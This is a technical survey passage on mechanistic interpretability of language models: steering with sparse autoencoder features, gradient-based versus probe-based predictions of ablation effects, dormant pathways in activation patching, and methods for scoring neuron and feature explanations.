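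But the random directions reduced the variety of words by about a third, and their answers failed the standard check twice as often as those from the three features. The search for placeholders looked for codes like the ones in the damaged recipes, so it would miss other kinds of damage. The experiment shows that these three features cause an unusual kind of failure, but not that they cause more damage overall than random directions.

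In Gemma, the damage came from amplifying three features together instead of suppressing them. At +200, 58.3% of answers to unrelated prompts failed the standard check, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size and none for one of the features alone at +200. Amplifying that one feature at +400, a slightly larger change than the joint one, made 38.9% of answers fail, so size explains part of the difference between one feature and three. In Llama, suppressing three features made 20.8% of answers fail, compared with 12.5% for an equally large change to one feature and none for random directions. Feature directions did more damage than random ones in Llama, but it's unclear whether combining features made any difference.

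### Input scores and output scores

Some features are hard to steer with because they mainly respond to what is already in the text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures this with two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a feature.

The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers strongly amplify the feature after the words "In my experience," and find the listed token that the model now ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, the model's result is

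$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is $P$ with steering minus $P$ without it. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a rank of 1,000 reduces $P$ by only 0.4%. The score is therefore close to the increase in the token's probability.

A feature in layer 8 of one model had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It fired on "primary", but steering it at a moderate strength did not make the model write about anything related to that word. At a high strength, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list contained forms of "hair", and at the right strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. When the strength was too high, the model only repeated "hair".

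Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low.

Features rarely score highly on both measures, probably because the model is trained to predict the next token. Such a feature would have to fire on a token and then promote the same token as the next one, but text seldom repeats a word immediately. The few features with two high scores tended to promote words that often follow the detected one. For example, a feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses".

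Steering worked better with features that had high output scores. Without selection, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to 1.1 to 1.4. Some improvement was inevitable, since the score and the test both count tokens from the same list. The score also comes from a single prompt, and a feature's effect on the logits can vary greatly between contexts, as the ablation results showed.

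Choosing features by their activations has similar problems. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour were not the best for producing it.

### The dispute over steering with SAEs

In early 2025, *AxBench*, a large comparison by Wu, Arora and colleagues, suggested that SAE features were poor tools for steering. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's feature labels for each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models, and steered the models towards each concept while the models followed ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

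Steering with SAE features scored 0.165 on average, while asking the model to include the concept scored 0.894. Another simple method, difference in means, scored 0.239. It steers with the average activation on text containing the concept minus the average on text without it. Using labelled examples to find the SAE feature that best detected each concept did not help, and those features averaged 0.157.

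Arad's group repeated the test on Gemma-2 9B and removed features with output scores below 0.1. The table compares their results with those from AxBench. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means (AxBench) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
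| SAE features (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, unfiltered (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, filtered by output score (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filtered scores are about three times those in AxBench, but much of the difference existed before filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that this may be because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is inconsistent. Filtering improved the scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. It also removed the concepts whose features were hardest to steer with, whereas the other methods were tested on every concept.

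In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They changed several parts of the setup:

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Features | sampled from Neuronpedia | up to 50 that best matched the topics of a Stack Exchange forum |
| Labels | written by language models | tags that users had given their posts |
| Steering | adding the direction | clamping the activation |
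| Strength | best of 14, chosen using 5 instructions | best of 20, chosen by cross-validation on 20 instructions |
| Autoencoders | the ones Neuronpedia had labelled | sparser ones, with 10 or 11 active features per token |

With these changes, features from several forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. They still scored below prompting, and the method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well, so the paper's title overstates the results.

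The choice of features and labels seems to explain most of the improvement. Using autoencoders that were less sparse made little difference, as did dropping the output score, one of the selection criteria. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench, so clamping and more careful tuning can't have contributed much. They also say that AxBench used a single strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one separately for each concept.

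The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. AxBench tested how well an SAE can steer towards concepts sampled from its automatic labels, and found that it steered poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether an SAE's most clearly identified features have the effects their labels suggest, and found that in Gemma they often do. The second question matters more for interpreting features.

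### What a steering result adds to a label

A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can produce a particular behaviour, which activating examples alone cannot show. The evidence is strongest when the text stays coherent, the behaviour was predicted in advance, and vectors of the same size in other directions don't produce it. It is weak when the effect appears only at strengths that degrade the model's output. Wu and colleagues found that responses followed instructions less well as steering strength increased, for every method they tested. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" for this reason. When they amplified an alcohol feature and asked for the French for "good evening", the model answered "Bonsoir" and then warned about excessive drinking.

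Even an improvement in accuracy can come mostly from disturbing the model. Lin and colleagues clamped a fifth of the features in one layer of a reasoning model, choosing those that drew on the widest context. The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 86.5% to 91.1%. Clamping the same number of random features as a control raised it to 90.1%, so the choice of features accounted for at most one point of the 4.6-point gain.

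Steering with a set of features can have a larger effect than steering with a random direction even if most of the features don't represent the concept they seem to. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that an earlier method had selected to help a model refuse harmful requests hidden inside harmless-looking text. Steering with all 25 raised the rate of successful defence from 51.1% to 88.7%, compared with 77.5% for a random direction of the same size. But 21 of the features fired almost exclusively on the first token of a prompt, whatever the request was about, so the improvement doesn't show that they recognise harmful requests. Steering with only those 21 raised the rate to 91.1%, while steering with the four that responded to content left it at 50.4%.

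## Why activation patterns do not determine the effect of an intervention

Several of the features described so far had effects that would have been hard to predict from the text that activates them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. Records of a model's activations and outputs usually aren't enough to determine what an edit to the activations will do, but the model's gradients are enough if the edit is small.

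### The first-order effect of an edit

Let $h$ be the activation vector and $F(h)$ the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the correct answer. An edit adds a vector $\Delta(h)$ to $h$. In steering, this vector is the same for every prompt. When a researcher removes a feature, it is minus the feature's contribution, so it varies with the feature's activation. The first-order effect of the edit is

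$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla F(h)$ gives the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate of $h$ increases. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts. If the gradient on one prompt is (2, −1) and the edit is (0.1, 0.3), the predicted change in the output is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1.

A backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives the whole gradient at once. One pass per prompt is therefore enough to estimate the effect of removing any feature at that layer. This method is called attribution patching.

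### Same data, opposite effects

Suppose two models have identical early layers, so every text produces the same activations in both. The activations have two coordinates, and the second is zero on every text in the data. The later layers calculate different outputs:

$$F_A(h) = h_1 + h_2 \qquad F_B(h) = h_1 - h_2$$

Both models output 1, 2 and 3 on the activations (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). But adding 1 to the second coordinate raises model A's output by 1 and lowers model B's by 1. Any statistic calculated from the activations and outputs is the same for both models, so it can't predict even the sign of the effect. A model that calculates $h_1 + 100h_2$ would also fit the data.

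The general proof works in the same way. Let $V$ contain every direction in which the observed activations differ from one another, along with all combinations of those directions. Choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to $V$ and an observed activation $h_0$, and define a new output function:

$$F_\zeta(h) = F(h) + \zeta \cdot (h - h_0)$$

For any observed $h$, the difference $h - h_0$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and the two functions agree on all the data. However, the gradient of the new function differs by $\zeta$ everywhere. If $\bar{u}$ is the average edit, the first-order effect changes from $\alpha$ to

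$$\alpha + \bar{u} \cdot \zeta$$

If $\bar{u}$ does not lie entirely in $V$, the effect can take any value, positive or negative, depending on the choice of $\zeta$. In the example, $V$ is the horizontal axis, and $\zeta = (0, -2)$ turns model A into model B. The proof assumes that adding a linear function to a possible model gives another possible model.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, typically more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside $V$. This is partly because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts in a group. Eleven points can differ in at most ten dimensions, while the smallest model's residual stream has 768. A large and varied corpus would cover many more directions, so the proof would rule out fewer predictions.

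The argument doesn't affect the use of heatmaps to show what a unit detects. The two models in the example share their early layers, so a unit in those layers has the same heatmap in both models, and the heatmap is correct for both. But it can't show what the later layers do with the unit's output.

### Three ways a linear probe goes wrong

To predict an intervention's effect from observations, researchers often fit a linear probe. Here, the probe is a straight line relating the output to a feature's score, the component of the activation vector along the feature's direction. The predicted effect is the line's slope multiplied by the average change in the score. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between this prediction and the first-order effect comes from exactly three sources.

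| Source of the gap | Activations in the data | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output curves between prompts | −1 or 1 | $h^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Other activations vary with the score | two coordinates that are always equal | $h_2$ | add 1 to $h_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| The edit is larger where the model is more sensitive | 0 or 2 | $h^2/4$ | set to zero | −0.5 | −1 |

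In the first example, the straight line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) has a slope of 1, but the curve's slope at both points is 3. In the second, the probe reads $h_1$, which predicts the output perfectly but does not affect it. This could easily happen with SAE features, since several often fire on the same text.

In the third example, the edit changes only the prompts with an activation of 2, where the gradient is 1. Both the edit and the gradient are zero on the other prompts. The average edit is −1 and the average gradient is 0.5, so their product is −0.5, but the average of the per-prompt products is −1. Sparse features are prone to this problem because removing them changes nothing on most tokens. For 17% to 52% of the features tested, depending on the model, this third source contributed more to the first-order effect than the product of the averages did.

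The third example also shows that gradients can misestimate the effect of an ablation. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, so the average effect is −0.5. The probe happens to be right, but the first-order effect is twice the actual effect.

### Predicting the effects of real ablations

Guo and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction on four models, each with an SAE on the residual stream at one layer. The prompts came from eleven tasks, including naming capitals, giving a word's last letter and adding two numbers. The researchers removed one feature at a time and measured the change in the correct answer's log-probability, in standard deviations for the task.

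| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with the actual effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with the actual effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

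The probe predicted the sign of the effect correctly less often than a coin flip would, mostly because it often predicted no change, which counted as a miss. It used only the last token of the prompt, where many features never fired. Removing such a feature at earlier tokens can still affect the answer through attention.

Averaging the score over all the prompt's tokens largely fixed this problem, but the probe's predictions were still too large. The gradient estimate was typically 6% to 30% as large as the averaged probes' predictions, and the two had opposite signs in 16% to 54% of cases.

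The gradient also had the advantage of using information from each prompt. When the researchers replaced each prompt's gradient with the average gradient from similar prompts, the errors rose to between 0.032 and 0.115, still well below the probe's. Most of the gradient's advantage therefore comes from measuring the model's sensitivity directly.

The gap was even larger for steering. The researchers chose 380 feature-task pairs with steep probe slopes and steered each feature by a quarter of a standard deviation of its score. The gradient had the correct sign every time, but the probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. These steps usually changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the gradient was almost certain to predict their effects well. The slopes were noisy because each group contained few prompts, but simulations showed that noise alone couldn't explain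 the gap.

Gradients were also useful for choosing features to remove. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation. In 23 of them, the gradient sets also had larger effects than sets chosen by FDFI, a statistical method that accounts for features that fire together. However, the average advantage over FDFI was within the margin of error, and in Gemma-2 2B the FDFI sets had larger effects on average.

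### The Turkey prompt

A feature ranking based on observations can fail to predict the effect of removing a feature. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2 9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. FDFI had selected 39 features for the task of naming a country's language. Removing the top-ranked feature raised the probability only to 0.353. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the correct answer less likely.

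Removing the top-ranked feature had almost no effect, even though it moved the activations four times as far as removing the other feature did. A large edit can have a tiny effect if it is nearly at right angles to the gradient. The gradient predicted changes in standardised log-probability of 0.012 for the top-ranked feature and 0.224 for the other, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

The contrast was smaller on two similar prompts. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of "Arabic" for Lebanon from 0.448 to 0.462, and the probability of "Italian" for Italy from 0.622 to 0.629. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that excluded tasks where FDFI's features had the larger effect. The example therefore shows that a ranking can fail this badly, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

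### How far to trust a gradient

A gradient describes how the model responds near its current activations, so it can misjudge the effect of a large edit. When Guo and colleagues steered the FDFI-selected features by their maximum activation, the gradient estimate was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of them, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, it was off by that much for 65% to 74%. The estimate can also be wrong when many features are removed together. For the Italy prompt, the gradient predicted that removing either of two sets of ten features would make "Italian" more likely, but both removals made it less likely.

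Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error from the curvature of the output. For an edit $\Delta$, the leading part of the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\, \nabla^2 F(h)\, \Delta$$

Here $\nabla^2 F$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. In the example with output $h^2/4$, the prompt with an activation of 2 has a gradient of 1 and an edit of −2, so the first-order estimate is −2. The second derivative is 0.5, so the correction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 1. Adding this to the estimate gives −1, the exact effect.

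Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score, which is 0.5 here. If the score is close to 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, and the estimate may even have the wrong sign. The calculation takes about three times as long as a single backward pass, so Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the estimates with high scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, splitting the edit into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82%.

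The curvature has to include the later layers. Across three groups of models, the curvature with later layers included was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the activation function alone made the estimates much worse.

### Dormant pathways

Measuring an intervention's effect directly avoids the errors of both probes and gradients, but the result can still mislead because an edit may produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrated this for activation patching along a direction, which replaces the component of the activations along that direction with its value from another input.

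Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x) \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Now consider the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the disconnected and dormant units. The hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) for an input of 1 and (5, 0, 5) for an input of 5. Replacing the first vector's component along $v$ with the second's adds (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The third unit's activation is still 1, and the output changed because the patch used the difference in the disconnected unit's activations to activate the dormant unit. This result could be mistaken for evidence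 that $v$ carries the input.

MLP layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, the output weights convert 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for illusory directions in a task where a sentence introduces Mary and John, then has John hand something to someone, and the model must name the recipient. The model uses the order of the names to predict "Mary". The researchers trained one direction in an MLP layer and another in the residual stream to carry the name order, then patched each between sentences with the names in opposite orders.

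| What the researchers replaced | Reduction in the preference for the correct name | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

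Patching the MLP direction reduced the model's preference by nearly half, but patching the whole layer slightly increased it. The MLP direction also lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in the same test, where the disconnected part was the part that three important attention heads cannot read. An effective MLP direction existed even after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, which suggests that such directions can exist whatever the layer has learned.

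The same mechanism may explain why a small edit to one MLP layer can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even if the layer doesn't seem to store the tower's location. Makelov and colleagues showed that these edits are nearly equivalent to changes along a single direction, and so can work by activating a dormant pathway.

### The dispute over the "illusion"

The researchers had found their directions with distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction for its effect on the output. Several of the method's developers responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They argue that the results are facts about how networks represent information and that "illusion" is the wrong word. Activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so even a genuine representation can have a large disconnected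 part.

The main example is the third unit in the copying network, which clearly carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 rather than to 5, so the genuine direction also fails the test.

That result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. If it is rescaled to length 1, patching along it gives the full output of 5. But the supposedly illusory direction then also passes the test, because its remainder points the same way. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling, so the reply is right that removing the disconnected part isn't a reliable test on its own.

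Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They think the MLP experiment found nothing, because the direction changed only 4.2% of answers. Makelov's group had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components usually share a signal. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so training may have found a direction that only produces one particular answer.

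Much of the dispute is about whether an explanation must show that the model normally uses a direction, or only that the direction can control the model. The patching result shows that the direction can control the model. However, the name task suggests that the model does not normally use it, since replacing the whole MLP layer did not weaken the preference for the correct name. The layer may contain two real signals that cancel out, but the result with random weights makes this less likely. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, through which all the information at a token position has to pass, and checking them with evidence beyond the final output.

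The problem could also affect SAEs trained on MLP activations. Their encoders can respond to variation in the activations that doesn't change the MLP's output, while their feature directions may still affect that output. Removing or amplifying such a feature could then change the output even though the feature's normal activity doesn't.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat dormant pathways as part of a wider problem, which is that interventions can move activations outside their natural distribution. They found this shift with three common interventions, including replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction. A claim about the output still holds if the shift doesn't affect later layers, but the shift can mislead researchers if it activates a hidden pathway, even when the model gives the expected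 answer. The paper proposes a training penalty that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. Christopher Potts co-wrote both this paper and the reply to Makelov's group.

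## Neurons and sparse autoencoder features under the same tests

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they expected features to be easier to interpret than neurons. Checking this requires a measure that works for both. Most such measures test how well a person or a language model can make predictions from a written explanation of a neuron or feature.

### Scoring an explanation

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation scoring in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-4 first described a GPT-2 neuron from text that strongly activated it. Given only this description, GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of new passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

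Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the predictions based on its description are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, even though the predictions miss one of the two active tokens. Strong activations dominate the score, so a description can ignore weak ones and still score well.

The choice of passages has a similar effect. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed OpenAI in testing each description on the 20 new passages with the highest activations and five random ones. The random passages penalise overly broad descriptions, but they chose no passages from the middle of the activation range. Bricken and colleagues point out that, for a sparse feature, this mixture mostly tests whether a description can distinguish large activations from zero.

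Choi's group automatically generated 25 descriptions of each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and kept the one with the best score. For one neuron, a description about stability and reliability scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote. Some of that gap may come from choosing the automatic descriptions by the same kind of score.

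Simulation is slow because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two faster tests. In detection, a judge model reads the description and picks out the passages that activate the unit. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the unit fires on those tokens. The description "LaTeX" might pass detection for Riggs's dollar-sign feature, but it would do worse at fuzzing because it doesn't specify the dollar sign.

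All three tests measure how well a description predicts what activates a unit. Paulo and colleagues also proposed intervention scoring, which measures how well a description fits the unit's effect. A judge compares the description with text the model writes while the unit is amplified and text it writes normally. This test identified some interpretable features that the activation-based tests had missed. The steering test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used for output-based descriptions works on the same principle.

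People can replace the judge model, but their ratings are expensive and noisy, and most studies show them only the highest-activating inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to cover a wider range of inputs. This method shows raters the most informative inputs more often, then gives those inputs less weight in the average so that the estimate still applies to the whole dataset. It cut the number of inputs needed by a factor of about 13. A statistical model of raters' mistakes cut the number of ratings per input by a factor of about three, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 40. The study compared explanations for vision networks, but the sampling problem is the same for language models.

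| Test | What the judge does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the activation on every token | what activates the unit |
| Detection | picks the passages that activate the unit | what activates the unit |
| Fuzzing | checks whether the highlighted tokens are the active ones | what activates the unit |
| Crowd ratings | people judge whether inputs fit the description | what activates the unit |
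| Promoted-token test | picks the tokens that the unit promotes | the unit's direct effect on the output |
| Intervention scoring | compares the description with steered text | the unit's total effect on the output |

### The first comparisons

The best-known comparison comes from Bricken and colleagues, whose blinded annotator scored 412 activation intervals from 162 neurons and features in a one-layer model. The median score for neurons was 0 out of 14, meaning the annotator couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented. The median for features was 12, meaning the annotator had a confident, specific hypothesis that fitted both the examples and the tokens the feature promoted.

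The researchers then ran a larger, automated version of the test. Claude wrote an explanation of each unit and used it to predict activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each. Half the examples came from across the unit's activation range, so the test didn't depend only on the strongest activations. Claude predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons.

"Towards Monosemanticity" also tested whether the same explanations could predict a unit's effects. Given an explanation and a token, Claude had to decide whether the unit promoted that token. Half of the tokens were among those the unit promoted most and the rest were random, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. This is evidence that the explanations describe more than patterns in the text, because Claude had written them only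 from examples of activations. The model had only one layer, so the tokens a unit promoted directly were nearly its whole effect. In a deeper model, the test would miss much of what an early feature does.

Features might have an unfair advantage in such tests because they are usually inactive, which makes them easier to describe. To address this, Paulo and colleagues kept only the most active neurons at each token and set the rest to zero, but features were still much more interpretable. However, when Ye and colleagues ran SAE tests directly on MLP neurons, neurons and features had a similar range of scores, with features only slightly ahead on some measures. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model and the test.

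### High-scoring explanations with little causal effect

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, re-examined OpenAI's explanations. They interpreted each one as two claims about a neuron and a concept. The first is that the neuron fires on all text that refers to the concept and on nothing else. The second is that the neuron carries the concept through the model, so copying its activation from one input to another should change the output accordingly.

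Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates on the first test and little or no causal effect on the second. A neuron may reliably detect a concept while many others carry the same information, as the ablation experiments showed, so the second result doesn't show that the explanations were wrong about what activates the neurons. But it does mean that a high simulation score can't be used as evidence that a neuron matters for the concept in its label. The study tested only neurons, so it doesn't show whether features would have done better.

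### Comparing distributions of activation

A unit that fires for several concepts could still distinguish them by how strongly it fires. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured this with a separability score. For $k$ concepts, let $p_i$ be the distribution of a unit's activations on text about concept $i$, and let $\bar{p}$ be the average of these distributions. The score is

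$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

$H$ is the entropy in bits, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a unit always has an activation of 3 on sports news and 7 on business news, each distribution has an entropy of 0 and their average has an entropy of 1 bit, so $D$ is 1. If a unit has the same distribution for both subjects, $D$ is 0.

The table shows the average scores for Gemma-2 2B and two autoencoders, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000.

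| Dataset | Model's own coordinates | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (4 classes) | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics (4 classes) | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions (6 classes) | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopaedia topics (14 classes) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of named entity (7 classes) | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Features scored higher on every dataset, but there are two reasons to be cautious. First, the units the paper calls "neurons" are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, and there is no particular reason to expect these to align with concepts. Neurons inside an MLP layer would be a stronger baseline. Second, the method assigns a score of 1 to any unit that fires for only one of the concepts. Sparse features are much more likely to meet this condition, and some fire so rarely that they meet it by chance.

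The researchers also tried to remove one concept from the model without affecting the others. The simplest method, full masking, sets the units most active for the concept to zero. Another, called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and reduces the activation by that proportion. Suppose an activation of 8 is three times as common in sports news as in business news and never occurs elsewhere. The probability that it came from sports news is 75%, so APP reduces it to 2. APP leaves activations far outside the concept's usual range unchanged.

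With APP, removing concepts through features was more precise than removing them through the model's own coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. With full masking, which sets the feature or coordinate to zero as in most ablation studies, features were more precise in only 19 of 40. In this experiment, features had an advantage only when the edit took account of how strongly they fired.

### Random networks and random features

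High interpretability scores mean little if features from an untrained network can achieve them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, automatic interpretability scores and measures of reconstruction quality were similar to those from the trained models.

A random network can produce such features because its input is already structured. Each token has its own vector, and a random layer turns different tokens into different patterns of activation. An SAE can recover those patterns as features that fire on a single word, such as "file". A judge who knows that a feature fires on "file" will do very well at detection, even though the network has learned nothing about files.

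Bricken and colleagues had anticipated this objection with their shuffled model. They first replied that the trained model's features were richer, a difference that an average score can hide. Heap and colleagues likewise recommend comparing SAEs with random baselines and measuring how abstract the SAEs' features are.

The second reply is that SAE training does not use the model's outputs, so any match between what activates a feature and what it promotes, such as the Arabic feature's, must come from the model. This is a good argument for features whose effects researchers have tested, but most automatic scores do not include such a test.

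In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues made the problem harder to dismiss by randomising part of the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed either the feature directions or the features' activation patterns at random values and trained the rest. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72.

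The editing result weakens the second reply, because it shows that a useful effect on the output doesn't require a learned direction. Each version was only partly random, so training could adapt the remaining parts to compensate. A dictionary of many thousands of random directions may also contain some that are close to useful ones. Either way, finding an interpretable, steerable feature doesn't show that the autoencoder has found a direction the model uses.

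The study also trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

### Absorption

Some errors come from the sparsity penalty. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features that seemed to detect a word's first letter. One fired on words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead, and its direction included the information that the word begins with S. Chanin and colleagues say the specific feature had "absorbed" the general one.

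A two-dimensional example shows why training encourages this. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" as (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1), so its activation vector on "short" is (1, 1). The autoencoder already has a feature for "begins with S" with direction (1, 0), and could learn either of two directions for "short".

| Direction of the "short" feature | Activation of the S feature on "short" | Activation of the "short" feature | Sparsity penalty |
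|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both options rebuild (1, 1) exactly. The second has the lower penalty, so training favours it, even though the first matches the model's own representation. The S feature then has an exception that its top-activating examples don't show.

Absorption also affects ablation. Subtracting the S feature's contribution on "short" changes nothing, because the feature is inactive there. Projecting out its direction would remove a component of 1, because the activation still contains the information about the letter. A researcher who used only subtraction might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need information about the first letter of "short". Steering instead adds too much, because amplifying the "short" feature also adds "begins with S".

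### Splitting

The researcher chooses the number of features, and changing it changes what the features mean. When Bricken and colleagues expanded their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 features, three Base64 features replaced the original one, and a dictionary of 16,384 features had many more. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context.

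When features split in larger dictionaries, their effects split along with their activations. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical text promoted general terms such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger one, a feature for "the" in machine-learning text promoted "dataset" and "classifier". Features can also merge as the dictionary grows, so they don't form a simple tree.

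Feature splitting complicates any comparison with neurons, because a model has a fixed number of neurons, but a researcher can make features narrower by training a larger autoencoder. Narrower features are probably easier to describe. The 65,000-feature autoencoder's higher separability scores fit this explanation, but they could also mean that it separates concepts more accurately.

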